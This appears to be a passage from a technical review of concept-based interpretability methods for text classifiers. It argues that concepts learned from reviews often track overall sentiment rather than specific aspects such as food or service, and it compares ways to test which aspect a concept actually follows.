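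For IMDB, Yeh et al. extracted four concepts from a four-layer convolutional network, which is much smaller than BERT and has an accuracy of 0.9. The concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which means that they predict the label with an accuracy of about 0.89, where chance is 0.5. As a further check, Yeh et al. added five of the excerpts nearest to a concept to the end of every test review. The average predicted score before the addition was 0.516, where 1 is positive.

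| Concept | Frequent words in its 500 nearest excerpts | Shapley credit | Average score after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst (168), awful (42), waste (34) | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not (58), too (23), never (14) | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | movies (19), love (15), good (12), character (11) | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent (50), wonderful (19), hilarious (15) | 0.141 | 0.678 |

(By definition the credits should add up to the completeness, but they add up to 0.90. Yeh and colleagues estimated them by regression, which may explain the gap.)

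Concept 1 has by far the strongest effect on the score, but concept 2 gets more credit, so the two measures of importance rank the concepts differently. Yeh et al. suspect that concept 2 detects mildly negative passages that concept 1 misses.

They describe the first two concepts as mostly negative and the last two as mostly positive. High completeness doesn't require separate concepts for opinions on acting, plot and so on, because when the label has only two values, a single concept that exactly follows the classifier's score for "positive" already has a completeness of 1. *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar vocabulary in a classifier designed to explain its own predictions. Its top IMDB keywords were mostly verdicts like "awful" and "superb", together with the digits 7, 8 and 9 from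 ratings that reviewers included in their text.

### Favouring concepts whose removal changes the prediction

A set of concepts can be complete even if some of them have no effect on the classifier's predictions. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a review that calls a film "a hot mess". Because "hot" often occurs with "mess", a method that relies on correlation could produce "weather" as a reason for the negative label, even though removing that concept would not change the prediction.

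Their method, HI-Concept, keeps the general design of ConceptSHAP, with directions as concepts and a network g that rebuilds the activations. It minimises

L = L_rec + L_reg + λₑL_enc + λ_cL_cau

L_rec is small when the rebuilt activations lead to the classifier's original prediction, and L_reg keeps the concepts coherent and distinct, as in ConceptSHAP. L_enc is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. The important addition is

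L_cau = −Σ |c(g(z with zᵢ = 0)) − c(g(z))|,

where z is the list of concept activations and the sum runs over the training texts and a random selection of concepts. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by making the prediction change more when a concept disappears. Zhao and colleagues switch this term on halfway through training, because pursuing both goals from the start usually reduces accuracy. From then on only the concept directions change.

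They measure each concept's importance by setting only that concept's activation to zero. The table shows their IMDB results with ten concepts. "Agreement" is how often the classifier makes the same prediction from the rebuilt activations as from the original ones, and "change" is the average change in agreement, in percentage points, when one concept is set to zero.

| Classifier | ConceptSHAP: agreement | ConceptSHAP: change | HI-Concept: agreement | HI-Concept: change |
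|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 84.4% | 1.3 | 88.8% | 11.1 |
| BERT | 95.8% | 0.1 | 93.0% | 9.0 |
| T5 | 0.0% | 20.2 | 99.5% | 62.5 |
| Llama-7B | 18.8% | 1.6 | 87.9% | 28.7 |

T5 and Llama-7B are language models that generate the label as text, and Llama-7B, from 2023, is small by current standards. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method, HI-Concept, helps large models most, but the comparison is hard to interpret because ConceptSHAP failed to reproduce the predictions of either model. Removing a concept from an explanation that already fails to reproduce the predictions reveals little, and the change of 20.2 for T5 must be an increase, since agreement started at zero. BERT provides a fairer comparison because both methods reproduce its predictions well, and there removing a concept makes much difference only with HI-Concept.

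Some of that difference is expected, because HI-Concept is trained to increase nearly the same quantity that the table reports. The effect of removing a concept is also measured through g, a network that is not part of the classifier, so a large change could partly reflect how g uses the concepts. The extra loss should discard a concept like "weather", which the classifier ignores. For reviews, however, it may favour general-sentiment concepts over opinions on single aspects, because a sentiment classifier predicts overall sentiment, and removing that concept would change its output more than removing most others.

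### Sparse autoencoders

COCKATIEL and the two methods after it typically describe a classifier with between 4 and 20 concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands but allows only a few to be active at a time. Researchers developed the technique mainly for language models that generate text. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies it to a BERT model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The paper also presents SAEfarer, a tool for inspecting the results.

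The autoencoder is a separate network with one hidden layer, trained on activations from a chosen layer of the classifier. It receives the activations h of a single token (a word or piece of a word), in this case 768 numbers, and tries to reproduce them:

z = Top₈(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + d

Training fits the matrices E and D and the vectors b and d by minimising the difference between h and ĥ. The hidden layer z has 6,144 units. Top₈ keeps the eight largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the autoencoder represents each token with only eight units. Each hidden unit, which Kerrigan and colleagues call a feature, serves as a concept, and its value in z is the concept activation.

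As in COCKATIEL, the output is a sum of patterns, each multiplied by its concept's activation. But the autoencoder learns from all classes at once, so praise and criticism can both shape its concepts. It also has more units, so some can be more specific. Kerrigan et al. found units that respond to hostages, to Nintendo consoles and to the first number in a sports score. Each token activates eight units, and SAEfarer counts a unit as active in an article if at least one token activates it, so an article of 40 tokens can have up to 320 active units.

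The training objective includes neither the label nor the prediction, so a unit may represent something the classifier never uses. To find the relevant units, SAEfarer counts each unit's activating articles by predicted and true label. To study a particular mistake, a user can rank units by the share of their articles that the classifier labels Business but that belong to Sci/Tech. Users can also rank units by the share predicted as Sports, for example, or the share with any wrong prediction.

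Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that these rankings show correlation, not causation. The artificial population of reviews from the first section shows how this could mislead for sentiment. Suppose a classifier ignores the food and predicts "positive" whenever a review praises the service. Of the reviews that praise the food, 80% also praise the service, so the classifier would predict "positive" for 80% of the reviews that activate a unit responding only to praise of the food. That unit would rank high even though deleting it would not change any predictions. SAEfarer also treats weak and strong activations alike, although weak ones tend to be noisier.

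Five doctoral students who study interpretability tried the tool for 30 minutes each. They generally liked the rankings, but some found units they could not interpret. They also wanted to see whole articles, because the snippets often lacked the context that explained an activation. Words elsewhere in an article affect each token's activations, so a snippet copied into the tool's test box might not activate the unit again.

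### How a sentiment concept gets an aspect name

All these methods produce unnamed directions or units. To name one, an analyst usually collects the texts that activate it most strongly, looks for what they have in common and writes a short description. This procedure can easily lead the analyst to name a concept after an aspect when it actually tracks overall sentiment.

In the artificial population, a general-sentiment concept has activation (F + S)/2, so its highest-scoring reviews all praise both the food and the service. An analyst looking for aspects could label it "good food", and every example would fit. For a true food-opinion concept, 80% of the highest-scoring reviews also praise the service, so there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that ten of them chosen at random all praise both, as they would for the general-sentiment concept. Reviews that praise the food but criticize the service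 distinguish the two concepts, because they score 1 on the food concept and 0 on the general one. But they never appear among the general concept's top examples, so an analyst who reads only those examples will not notice the difference.

An analyst is more likely to mistake a general-sentiment concept for one about a specific aspect when reviewers mention that aspect often. In CEBaB, for example, restaurant reviewers give opinions on food far more often than on noise. The top examples of a general-sentiment concept would therefore contain many food words, and an analyst could conclude that the concept is about food.

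Yeh and colleagues write that their third IMDB concept seems to discuss the plot without directly praising or criticising the film. In the concept's 500 nearest excerpts, "character" appears 11 times, but "love" appears 15 times and "good" 12 times. The most frequent word, "movies", appears only 19 times, so the excerpts have little vocabulary in common. Adding these excerpts to reviews raised the average score from 0.516 to 0.594. This evidence fits the label "mildly positive" at least as well as "plot".

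Top examples can also make a concept look narrower than it is. Kerrigan and colleagues show a unit whose strongest activations all concern nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones concern international conflict in general. Another unit responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle but also, more weakly, to the word "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. Similarly, a concept whose strongest examples praise the food might also respond, more weakly, to praise of anything.

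Using a language model to name concepts does not solve the problem if the model is given the same evidence. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 lists of keywords and prompted it, as an expert in "topic labeling", for a word or phrase that summarises the topic. This suits news articles, but for reviews it assumes that the concept has a topic. Given "delicious, friendly, perfect, waiter, dessert", a model that follows the instruction will probably answer "restaurant service" or "dining" rather than "approval". The keyword lists also leave out the texts in which the words occurred and the texts that did not activate the concept. Jourdan and colleagues suggest making their hand-written names more objective with topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together. This would make the names more consistent, but it has the same bias towards subjects over opinions.

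Zhao and colleagues tested whether their explanations help people by having four doctoral students predict how BERT would classify news articles. The students' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 80.5% when they saw highlighted words and topic keywords from HI-Concept, but fell to 68.5% with explanations from ConceptSHAP. The improvement with HI-Concept does not show that the concepts were named correctly. In a review classifier, the name "good food" could help people predict the label just as well if the concept followed overall sentiment, because reviews that praise the food are usually favourable.

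## Why a concept learned from reviews can track overall sentiment

An analyst who calls a general-sentiment concept "good food" has misnamed it, but the classifier may not have a concept specific to food. This can happen for three reasons, and removing one leaves the other two in place. Diners' opinions of different aspects tend to agree, training on the overall label doesn't require the classifier to separate them, and the underlying language model probably had a direction for sentiment before it was trained on reviews.

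### Opinions that rise and fall together

In the artificial population, half the reviews praise the food and half praise the service, so F and S each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is then the average of F × S. The product is +1 in the 80% of reviews where the two opinions agree and −1 in the other 20%, so

corr(F, S) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

A detector that reads only the service, and reports the result as the opinion of the food, is right in 80% of reviews. Overall sentiment, O = (F + S)/2, is a closer substitute. Its variance is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6)/4 = 0.8 and its covariance with F is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, which gives

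corr(F, O) = 0.8/√0.8 ≈ 0.894

The figure for service is the same. An analyst who checks a "good food" concept against food ratings could therefore find a correlation of 0.894 even if the concept isn't specific to food. Some of this correlation would remain even if opinions of food and service were unrelated, because food makes up half of overall sentiment. If F and S correlate at ρ, then corr(F, O) = √((1 + ρ)/2), which is still 0.707 when ρ is 0.

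The beer ratings follow much the same pattern, with an average correlation of about 0.64. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, report that taste and the overall score have the strongest correlation, at 0.791. Antognini, Musat and Faltings (2019), in *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents*, leave out the overall score and report an average correlation of 0.718 for the four remaining beer aspects and 0.630 for five hotel aspects. Leaving out the overall score should, if anything, lower the average, so Antognini and colleagues probably processed the ratings differently. If every pair of the four beer ratings had a correlation of 0.718 and all four had the same variance, each would have a correlation of 0.89 with their average.

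A concept learned from reviews can track overall sentiment partly because of factors outside the text. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) describes shared causes, such as a reputable brand, that make a beer likely to both smell and taste good. Praise of the taste then predicts the aroma rating, even though the reviewer didn't base that rating on the taste.

Antognini and colleagues also tested how well a single sentiment value predicts the sentiment of every aspect in a review. They trained a model to predict the majority sentiment across the aspects and used its answer for each one. On beer reviews it had an average F1 of 73.0, compared with 78.9 for their best model, which predicts each aspect separately. On hotel reviews the scores were 85.9 and 90.8. The gap was widest, at 12 points, for the fourth hotel aspect, which is location if the results follow the paper's order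 of aspects. That would make sense, since a badly run hotel can still be in a good location.

### Subsets with weaker correlations

Lei and colleagues trained two networks together to identify the words behind a rating. The first selects a few words from the review, and the second predicts the rating from those words alone. If the passage about taste predicts the aroma rating nearly as well as the passage about aroma does, training only weakly favors selecting the aroma passage.

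They therefore built a separate training set for each aspect. They fitted a linear regression to predict the aspect's rating from the other four scores, then kept picking the reviews with the largest errors until the correlation in the selection began to rise sharply. In the artificial population, the regression predicts F as 0.6 × S. Its error is 0.4 when the opinions agree and 1.6 when they disagree, so the procedure picks the mixed reviews first. From 1,000 reviews, it could pick all 200 mixed ones and 200 in which the opinions agree. In that subset, F and S are uncorrelated, so guessing the opinion of the food from the opinion of the service is right only half the time.

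The real subsets have 80,000 to 90,000 reviews each. Lei and colleagues dropped taste because its correlation with overall sentiment stayed above 0.5. For the other three aspects, between 80% and 96% of the selected words came from sentences about the right aspect.

The best test of how much the correlation matters comes from Plyler, Green and Chi's *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022). They trained an updated version of this method, using small transformers, on the decorrelated subsets and on the same number of ordinary beer reviews. "Precision" is the share of selected words that human annotators assigned to the aspect.

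| Aspect | Precision, ordinary reviews | Precision, decorrelated | Accuracy, ordinary reviews | Accuracy, decorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 56% | 87% | 76% | 81% |
| Aroma | 45% | 80% | 79% | 78% |
| Palate | 35% | 46% | 83% | 69% |

For aroma, accuracy is almost the same in both columns, but on ordinary reviews more than half of the selected words concern something else. For palate, the model is more accurate on ordinary reviews even though it finds the right words less often, presumably because words about other aspects help it there. (The palate result on decorrelated reviews varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points.)

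Plyler and colleagues also weakened the correlation by adding reviews in which a model had rewritten the selected passage to express the opposite opinion. Precision for aroma on ordinary reviews rose from 45% to 62%. Adding rewritten reviews that kept the original opinion didn't help, so the extra data alone can't account for the gain.

A model trained to predict ratings of one aspect sometimes relies on the reviewer's overall verdict instead of the text about that aspect. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) reports that the method of Lei and colleagues, trained on aroma or palate ratings, selected the reviewer's "overall" sentences in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven passes through the data.

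Many later studies adopted the decorrelated subsets. Antognini and colleagues objected that these subsets don't reflect the real distribution of ratings and that earlier work had excluded the most correlated aspects. For the same reason, Antognini and Faltings kept the natural distribution when they trained ConRAT, their model that selects several passages, and evaluated all five beer aspects instead of three. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) reports that studies of spurious correlation use the original reviews, while studies of other problems use the decorrelated subsets.

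The objection seems right when the goal is to explain an existing classifier. A classifier trained on a decorrelated subset is a different classifier, and its concepts may be better separated than those of the one people use. Mixed reviews are still useful for testing.

### Training on the overall label alone

Reviews with less correlated aspect ratings helped Lei and colleagues because they trained their model on those ratings. Such reviews would help a classifier much less if it learned only from the overall label.

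Suppose a network has already read both opinions from the text and holds them in its last hidden activations, h. A linear output layer computes the score s = w · h + b, and the loss L depends only on s and the correct label. (With two labels, s is the difference between their scores.) Here are two such networks, both with b = 0:

| Network | Activations h | Weights w | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
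| Separate | (F, S) | (½, ½) | (F + S)/2 |
| Merged | ((F + S)/2, 0) | (1, 0) | (F + S)/2 |

One classifier has an ideal aspect-sentiment concept for food and another for service. A second classifier has one general-sentiment concept and an unused unit. The two classifiers give every review the same score, so they have the same loss and the same accuracy on any test set.

The gradient shows why training doesn't favour the first:

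∂L/∂h = (∂L/∂s) w

For any review, the loss can push the activations only along w. In the separate network, w points along (1, 1), so food and service count equally. The difference between the two opinions, F − S, lies along (1, −1), at right angles to w, so the loss neither preserves nor removes it. This would be true even if the two opinions were uncorrelated across reviews.

Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises the sum of the squared weights, favours merging. If the layer before h receives F and S as inputs, the separate network needs weights of 1 and 1 there and ½ and ½ at the output, for a total of 2.5. The merged network needs ½ and ½, then 1, for a total of 1.5. Rescaling the layers to make each total as small as possible gives 2 and 1.41, so the merged network still has the smaller penalty.

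The argument applies only after the network has processed both opinions. Earlier layers have to process "delicious" and "rude" before the network can combine them, and later nonlinear layers may need the two opinions as separate inputs. We should therefore expect the network to merge them mainly near the output. Jourdan and colleagues split RoBERTa near its output, and most of the leading concepts they found in film reviews were overall judgments of the film.

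An experiment with ConRAT fits this account. Antognini and Faltings trained it on the overall beer rating alone, with one penalty for selecting overlapping passages and another for selecting passages with similar representations. They then removed each penalty in turn.

| Version of ConRAT (five concepts) | Accuracy on the overall label | Precision against aspect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 89.6% | 47.6% |
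| No penalty for overlap | 91.1% | 31.5% |
| No penalty for similarity | 90.9% | 34.5% |

Without a penalty, the model predicts the label slightly better but matches the aspects much worse. Antognini and Faltings attribute the gain in accuracy to spurious correlation. It may also arise because the passages most useful for predicting an overall rating are often general verdicts, which are valid evidence for that rating. The label alone did not lead the model to separate the aspects. These results are from 2021 and come from recurrent networks, and a match with aspect passages is evidence only that a concept tracks an aspect's topic.

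Training on aspect ratings can instead produce concepts specific to one aspect. *EDUCE* was trained on four aspect ratings as well as the overall score. One of its concepts had a precision of 97% for appearance, and the excerpts for that concept mostly describe the beer's colour and foam. Only some of its concepts were this specific, and the model differs from ConRAT in too many ways for a direct comparison.

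Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, point out that when a model learns concepts without concept labels, the task label supervises them only weakly, so the developer has no control over what those concepts come to represent.

### Sentiment in language models before fine-tuning

Most classifiers in this literature start from a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. If that model represents approval along one direction, a classifier for overall sentiment can use that direction.

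In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training used no sentiment labels, but one unit followed sentiment closely. A threshold on that unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Holding the unit at +1 or −1 during text generation produced mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable reviews, respectively.

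The same model did less well on Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses. Its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and using 10,000 times more training data added little more than one percentage point. Radford and colleagues suggest that hospitality, location and atmosphere matter for businesses but do not appear in product reviews. General approval seems to have carried over to the new domain at once, but not the aspects specific to it. The final accuracy was still 95.22%, so a classifier can get most labels right without those aspects.

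Six years later, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, reported a similar result for transformers. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of text-generating models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Five methods of finding a sentiment direction from adjectives in template sentences ("I thought this movie was …") gave similar directions in GPT-2's first layer. On sentences and phrases from real film reviews, removing the direction eliminated 76% of the accuracy above chance. For a model with 90% accuracy on two equally common labels, this would mean a drop to about 60%.

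Their other results show that one direction carries much, but not all, of the sentiment that these models use. Swapping the sentiment values of a favourable and an unfavourable text reversed every prediction on the templates but only 53.5% on the real reviews. Using two dimensions instead of one lowered the figure for real reviews to 49.0%, and using three lowered it to 39.4%, perhaps because the extra dimensions fitted peculiarities of the templates.

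These experiments also did not test opposing opinions of different aspects, since the templates express a single attitude to a whole film. A model could use one direction for all sentiment and still keep opinions separate by storing them at different places in the text. Tigges and colleagues found that the models collect sentiment at commas and names, and removing the direction at commas alone accounted for almost half of the 76% loss. In "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", approval might be stored at the comma and disapproval at "waiter". A classifier that reads one vector for the whole text has to combine the two, which gives a single total if both lie along the same direction.

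These models are small by current standards, and none is a BERT-type encoder. It is reasonable to guess from this evidence that RoBERTa has a similar direction before fine-tuning, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

### When general sentiment is the correct explanation

One could object that none of this is a fault in the explanation. If a classifier's predictions are based on overall sentiment, a general-sentiment concept describes it faithfully. The mistake is calling that concept "good food", which a more accurate name would fix. A method that required separate concepts for food and service would describe distinctions that the classifier doesn't make.

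In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) distinguish between explanations that are faithful to a model's prediction and explanations that are faithful to the data. In one example, which they admit to having cherry-picked, the selecting network picks out a full stop as the reason for a favourable rating of a beer's appearance. This explanation is faithful to the model, because the predicting network had learned to treat the full stop as a sign of the positive label, but punctuation has nothing to do with how the beer looks. Someone who wants to know why drinkers liked the beer needs an explanation that is faithful to the data, whereas someone auditing the classifier needs one that is faithful to the model, and for that purpose the objection is sound.

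A concept that tracks overall sentiment nearly restates the prediction, because overall sentiment is what the classifier predicts. An explanation such as "The review is positive because it is favourable" doesn't show which parts of the review mattered, even if it is true.

"General sentiment" can also be the wrong name. Suppose a classifier's score is 0.9F + 0.1S, so it depends mostly on the opinion of the food. If a diner who praised both the food and the service changes only the opinion of the food, the score falls from 1 to −0.8. Changing only the opinion of the service lowers it to 0.8. An analyst could still easily accept the general label, because the score correlates at 0.93 with overall sentiment in the artificial population.

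## Measuring which aspect a concept tracks in labelled reviews

Separate labels for each aspect can show whether a concept tracks one aspect or overall sentiment, even when the two are strongly correlated. The simplest tests compare a concept's activation on each review with the reviewer's opinions of aspects such as food and service.

### A table of concepts against aspects

A natural start is a table with a row for each concept and a column for each aspect, filled with correlations. Here is such a table for four possible concepts in the artificial population, with the results of two better tests alongside:

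| Concept activation | Correlation with food | Correlation with service | Regression weights (food, service) | Gap on mixed reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0.6 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| S | 0.6 | 1 | (0, 1) | −2 |
| 0.9F + 0.1S | 1.00 | 0.66 | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.6 |
| (F + S)/2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

The correlations are a poor guide to which aspect a concept tracks, because opinions of the food and the service usually agree. The pure food concept depends only on the food but still correlates with service at 0.6, and the general concept correlates with food at 0.89. Random noise in a concept's activations lowers every correlation in its row by the same factor, so the size of any single correlation is even less informative.

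Regression takes both opinions into account at once:

a = β₀ + β_F F + β_S S + error

Here a is the concept activation, and β_F measures how much it changes with the opinion of the food when the opinion of the service stays fixed. In the artificial population, the least-squares weights satisfy

cov(a, F) = β_F + 0.6β_S
cov(a, S) = 0.6β_F + β_S

For the food concept the two covariances are 1 and 0.6, so the weights are (1, 0). For the general concept both covariances are 0.8, so the weights are (0.5, 0.5). Activations in a real network have arbitrary units, so the ratio between the weights matters more than their size.

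Real reviews often skip an aspect, so the regression needs two variables per aspect: whether the review mentions it (1 or 0), and the opinion (+1, −1, or 0 if there is none). An aspect-topic concept has its weight on the mention, and an aspect-sentiment concept on the opinion. A concept whose activation cannot be negative, like those in COCKATIEL, might have an activation of 1 when a review praises the food and 0 otherwise. That activation equals (mention + opinion)/2, so the concept gets a weight of 0.5 on each variable. Its weight on the mention therefore doesn't show that the concept is only about the topic.

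### Errors in the regression weights

Wrong labels can make a pure concept look contaminated. If annotators mislabel the opinion of the food in a random 10% of the artificial reviews, the pure food concept's weights on the food and service labels change from (1, 0) to about (0.67, 0.28). The service label gets some weight because it helps to correct the faulty food labels. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) lists CEBaB among the datasets with noisy, missing and subjective concept labels, so a modest weight on a second aspect in CEBaB is weak evidence of contamination.

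An aspect without labels causes the opposite confusion. Suppose diners' opinions of the decor correlate at 0.6 with their opinions of food and of service, and a concept follows the decor alone. If the regression includes only food and service, the weights are (0.375, 0.375), which looks like general sentiment. The fit distinguishes this concept from the general one, because food and service explain only 45% of the variation in the decor concept but all the variation in the general one.

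In the artificial population, adding the overall rating as a third variable cannot separate food from general approval. Overall sentiment O is exactly (F + S)/2, so the food concept equals both F and 2O − S, and the regression has no unique set of weights. Real overall ratings are not exact averages, but they are often close enough to make the weights unstable.

### Reviews where the aspects disagree

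When F and S always agree, no regression can tell their effects apart. The evidence that separates food from service therefore comes entirely from the 20% of reviews that praise one and criticise the other. The last column of the table gives the average activation for reviews that praise the food and criticise the service, minus the average for reviews that do the opposite. This difference is 2 for the food concept and 0 for the general one. In the other 80% of reviews, both concepts have an activation of 1 when the opinions are favourable and −1 when they are not.

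This check doesn't assume that opinions add up. The average activations also contain more information than the gap. For example, a concept that is 1 if the diner praised anything and −1 otherwise has regression weights of (0.5, 0.5) and a gap of 0, the same as a general sentiment concept. But its activation is 1 on both kinds of mixed review, while the general concept's is 0.

The drawback is the small number of reviews, since a sample of 100 would contain about 10 of each mixed kind. If the activations have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the gap is about 0.45, which is small enough to recognise a pure food concept but not to detect a slight dependence on service. Mixed reviews may also differ in style, for example by containing "but" more often.

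Reviews that don't mention an aspect provide another check. For example, most CEBaB texts with a noise label express no view on noise. A concept for opinions on noise should have about the same activation in all those that express no view on it. If its activation rises with their star rating, it must be responding to something else, most likely approval of the other aspects.

### Dependence that averages miss

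Some concepts depend on the aspect opinions in ways that none of these comparisons detect. Suppose a concept's activation is 1 when the opinions of food and service disagree and 0 when they agree. The two opinions completely determine the activation, but the concept's correlations, regression weights and gap on mixed reviews are all zero.

Conditional mutual information detects this kind of dependence. It builds on entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The conditional mutual information between a concept and the opinion of the food, given the opinion of the service, is

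I(a; F | S) = H(F | S) − H(F | a, S)

This is how much the concept reduces our uncertainty about the food opinion once we know the service opinion. In the artificial population, H(F | S) is 0.72 bits.

| Concept activation | I(a; F \| S) | I(a; S \| F) |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.72 | 0 |
| (F + S)/2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 if the opinions disagree, else 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.9F + 0.1S | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The last row shows a drawback of this sensitivity. Without noise, 0.9F + 0.1S takes a different value for each combination of opinions, so the service opinion can be recovered exactly from it, even though it depends only slightly on that opinion. Conditional mutual information shows whether a concept contains information about a second aspect, but the regression weights better show how strongly the concept's activation responds to that aspect.

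To estimate I(a; S | F) from real reviews, an analyst can train one classifier to predict the service label from the food label, and another to predict it from the food label and the concept activation. The estimate is the first classifier's average log loss on new reviews minus the second's. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested this approach for a related quantity on artificial data where they controlled the true dependence. They first calibrated the classifiers, because the method needs predicted probabilities that match actual accuracy. Of the three classifier types they tried, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the most reliable estimates. A few estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be, so a small positive estimate could also be due to error.

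Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, used a non-linear version of the concept-by-aspect table for images. They trained a model such as a random forest to predict the true concepts from the learned ones, and recorded how much each prediction relied on each learned concept. If Pᵢⱼ is the share of learned concept i's relevance that belongs to true concept j, out of k, its disentanglement score is

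Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_k Pᵢⱼ

With two aspects, shares of (1, 0) give a score of 1, shares of (0.5, 0.5) give 0, and shares of (0.9, 0.1) give 0.53. Researchers found that how well a model predicts labels was not strongly correlated with the quality of its concepts.

This score has a weakness for reviews, because a concept's relevance depends on which other concepts are in the set. If the set contains a pure food concept and a general one, the forest needs both to predict the opinion of the service, since S = 2O − F. The food concept would then score lower even though it tracks only food. Regressing each concept on the aspects avoids this problem.

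### Overlap with marked passages in Beer

The best-known alignment test compares passages of text instead of ratings. It uses the marked passages in the 994 annotated beer reviews. Antognini and Faltings measured how well the passages that ConRAT selects match them, and Jourdan and colleagues did the same for COCKATIEL, which factorises the activations of a trained classifier. For one concept and one aspect,

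precision = words in both / words selected for the concept
recall = words in both / words marked for the aspect
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a concept selects 20 words, and 10 of them fall in a 25-word passage about aroma, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%. Both models learned only from the overall rating. The scores below are percentages from the "l = 20" half of Jourdan and colleagues' comparison.

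| Aspect | COCKATIEL: precision | COCKATIEL: recall | COCKATIEL: F1 | ConRAT: precision | ConRAT: recall | ConRAT: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 67.5 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 57.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Aroma | 34.1 | 42.3 | 37.7 | 31.9 | 35.5 | 33.6 |
| Palate | 24.8 | 46.7 | 32.4 | 29.0 | 36.3 | 32.3 |
| Taste | 36.1 | 73.3 | 48.4 | 56.5 | 33.9 | 42.4 |
| Average | 40.6 | 58.4 | 47.0 | 43.8 | 39.7 | 40.9 |

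COCKATIEL has lower average precision than ConRAT, although Jourdan and colleagues describe it as better on precision, recall and F1. COCKATIEL's lead in F1 comes from recall. On palate the two methods are nearly tied, and three-quarters of the words that COCKATIEL's best palate concept selects are not about palate.

Both did better than several older methods, the best of which averaged 33.8. Antognini and Faltings had trained the older methods separately on the ratings for each aspect, and they suspect that these methods did worse because the aspect ratings are correlated.

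#### Two meanings of "l"

A more serious problem is that the comparison matches number of concepts with passage length. Jourdan and colleagues use l for the number of concepts, either 10 or 20. Antognini and Faltings use ℓ for the length of each selected passage, either 10 or 20 words. Their model had ten concepts at both lengths, and they kept the five that overlapped least. The ConRAT scores in the two papers are identical, so Jourdan and colleagues compared COCKATIEL with 10 concepts to ConRAT with 10-word passages.

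That half of the comparison is unfair to ConRAT. Its average F1 falls from 40.9 with 20-word passages to 23.8 with 10-word passages, while COCKATIEL's falls only from 47.0 to 45.5 when it has fewer concepts. Because ConRAT's passages have a fixed length, its precision and recall imply that the marked taste passages average about 34 words. Even a perfectly placed 10-word passage would then have a recall of about 29% and an F1 of about 45, below COCKATIEL's 50.9 on taste.

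The comparison at 20 is less distorted, but it still pairs 20 concepts with 20-word passages. When Antognini and Faltings gave ConRAT 20 concepts, its average F1 fell from 44.9 to 32.8 (both averages include a fifth aspect, the overall verdict). The two classifiers also differ in architecture and training reviews. The scores show that both methods find some aspect-specific text, but not which method finds it better.

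#### What the overlap can't show

Jourdan and colleagues used all the annotated reviews to choose the concept with the highest F1 for each aspect, then reported its F1 on the same reviews. The highest of 20 scores will be partly due to luck, which biases the reported F1 upward. Choosing the concepts on half of the reviews and scoring them on the other half would remove this bias. Antognini and Faltings also matched concepts to aspects by hand, but they chose from only five concepts.

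The search does not require a different concept for each aspect, so one broad concept could be the best match for two of them. A full table of F1 scores for every concept against every aspect would show whether this happened. A baseline would also help. By the same calculation as for taste, passages about palate average about 16 words, and the reviews in Antognini and Faltings's sample average 184. A concept that selected the entire review would therefore have an F1 of about 16% for palate. COCKATIEL's 32.4% is twice that, without any adjustment for choosing the best of 20.

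The test also does not measure how important each concept is to the classifier, as Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge. Reporting each matched concept's Sobol index next to its F1 would show whether the classifier relies on the concepts that match human aspects or on others.

The marks record topics, not opinions, which is their main limit for telling aspect opinions from overall sentiment. A concept that selected exactly the aroma passages, favourable or not, would score 100%. A perfect "good aroma" concept would score lower because it would select only the favourable passages. If these make up half of the marked text, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 67%.

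In a separate test, Antognini and Faltings showed people only the selected passage and asked them to guess both the aspect and the sentiment, which they would get right 10% of the time by chance. ConRAT did best across 5,000 examples from five methods. But readers can recognise praise in a passage whether or not the model responds to it, so this result is evidence about the text rather than the concept activations.

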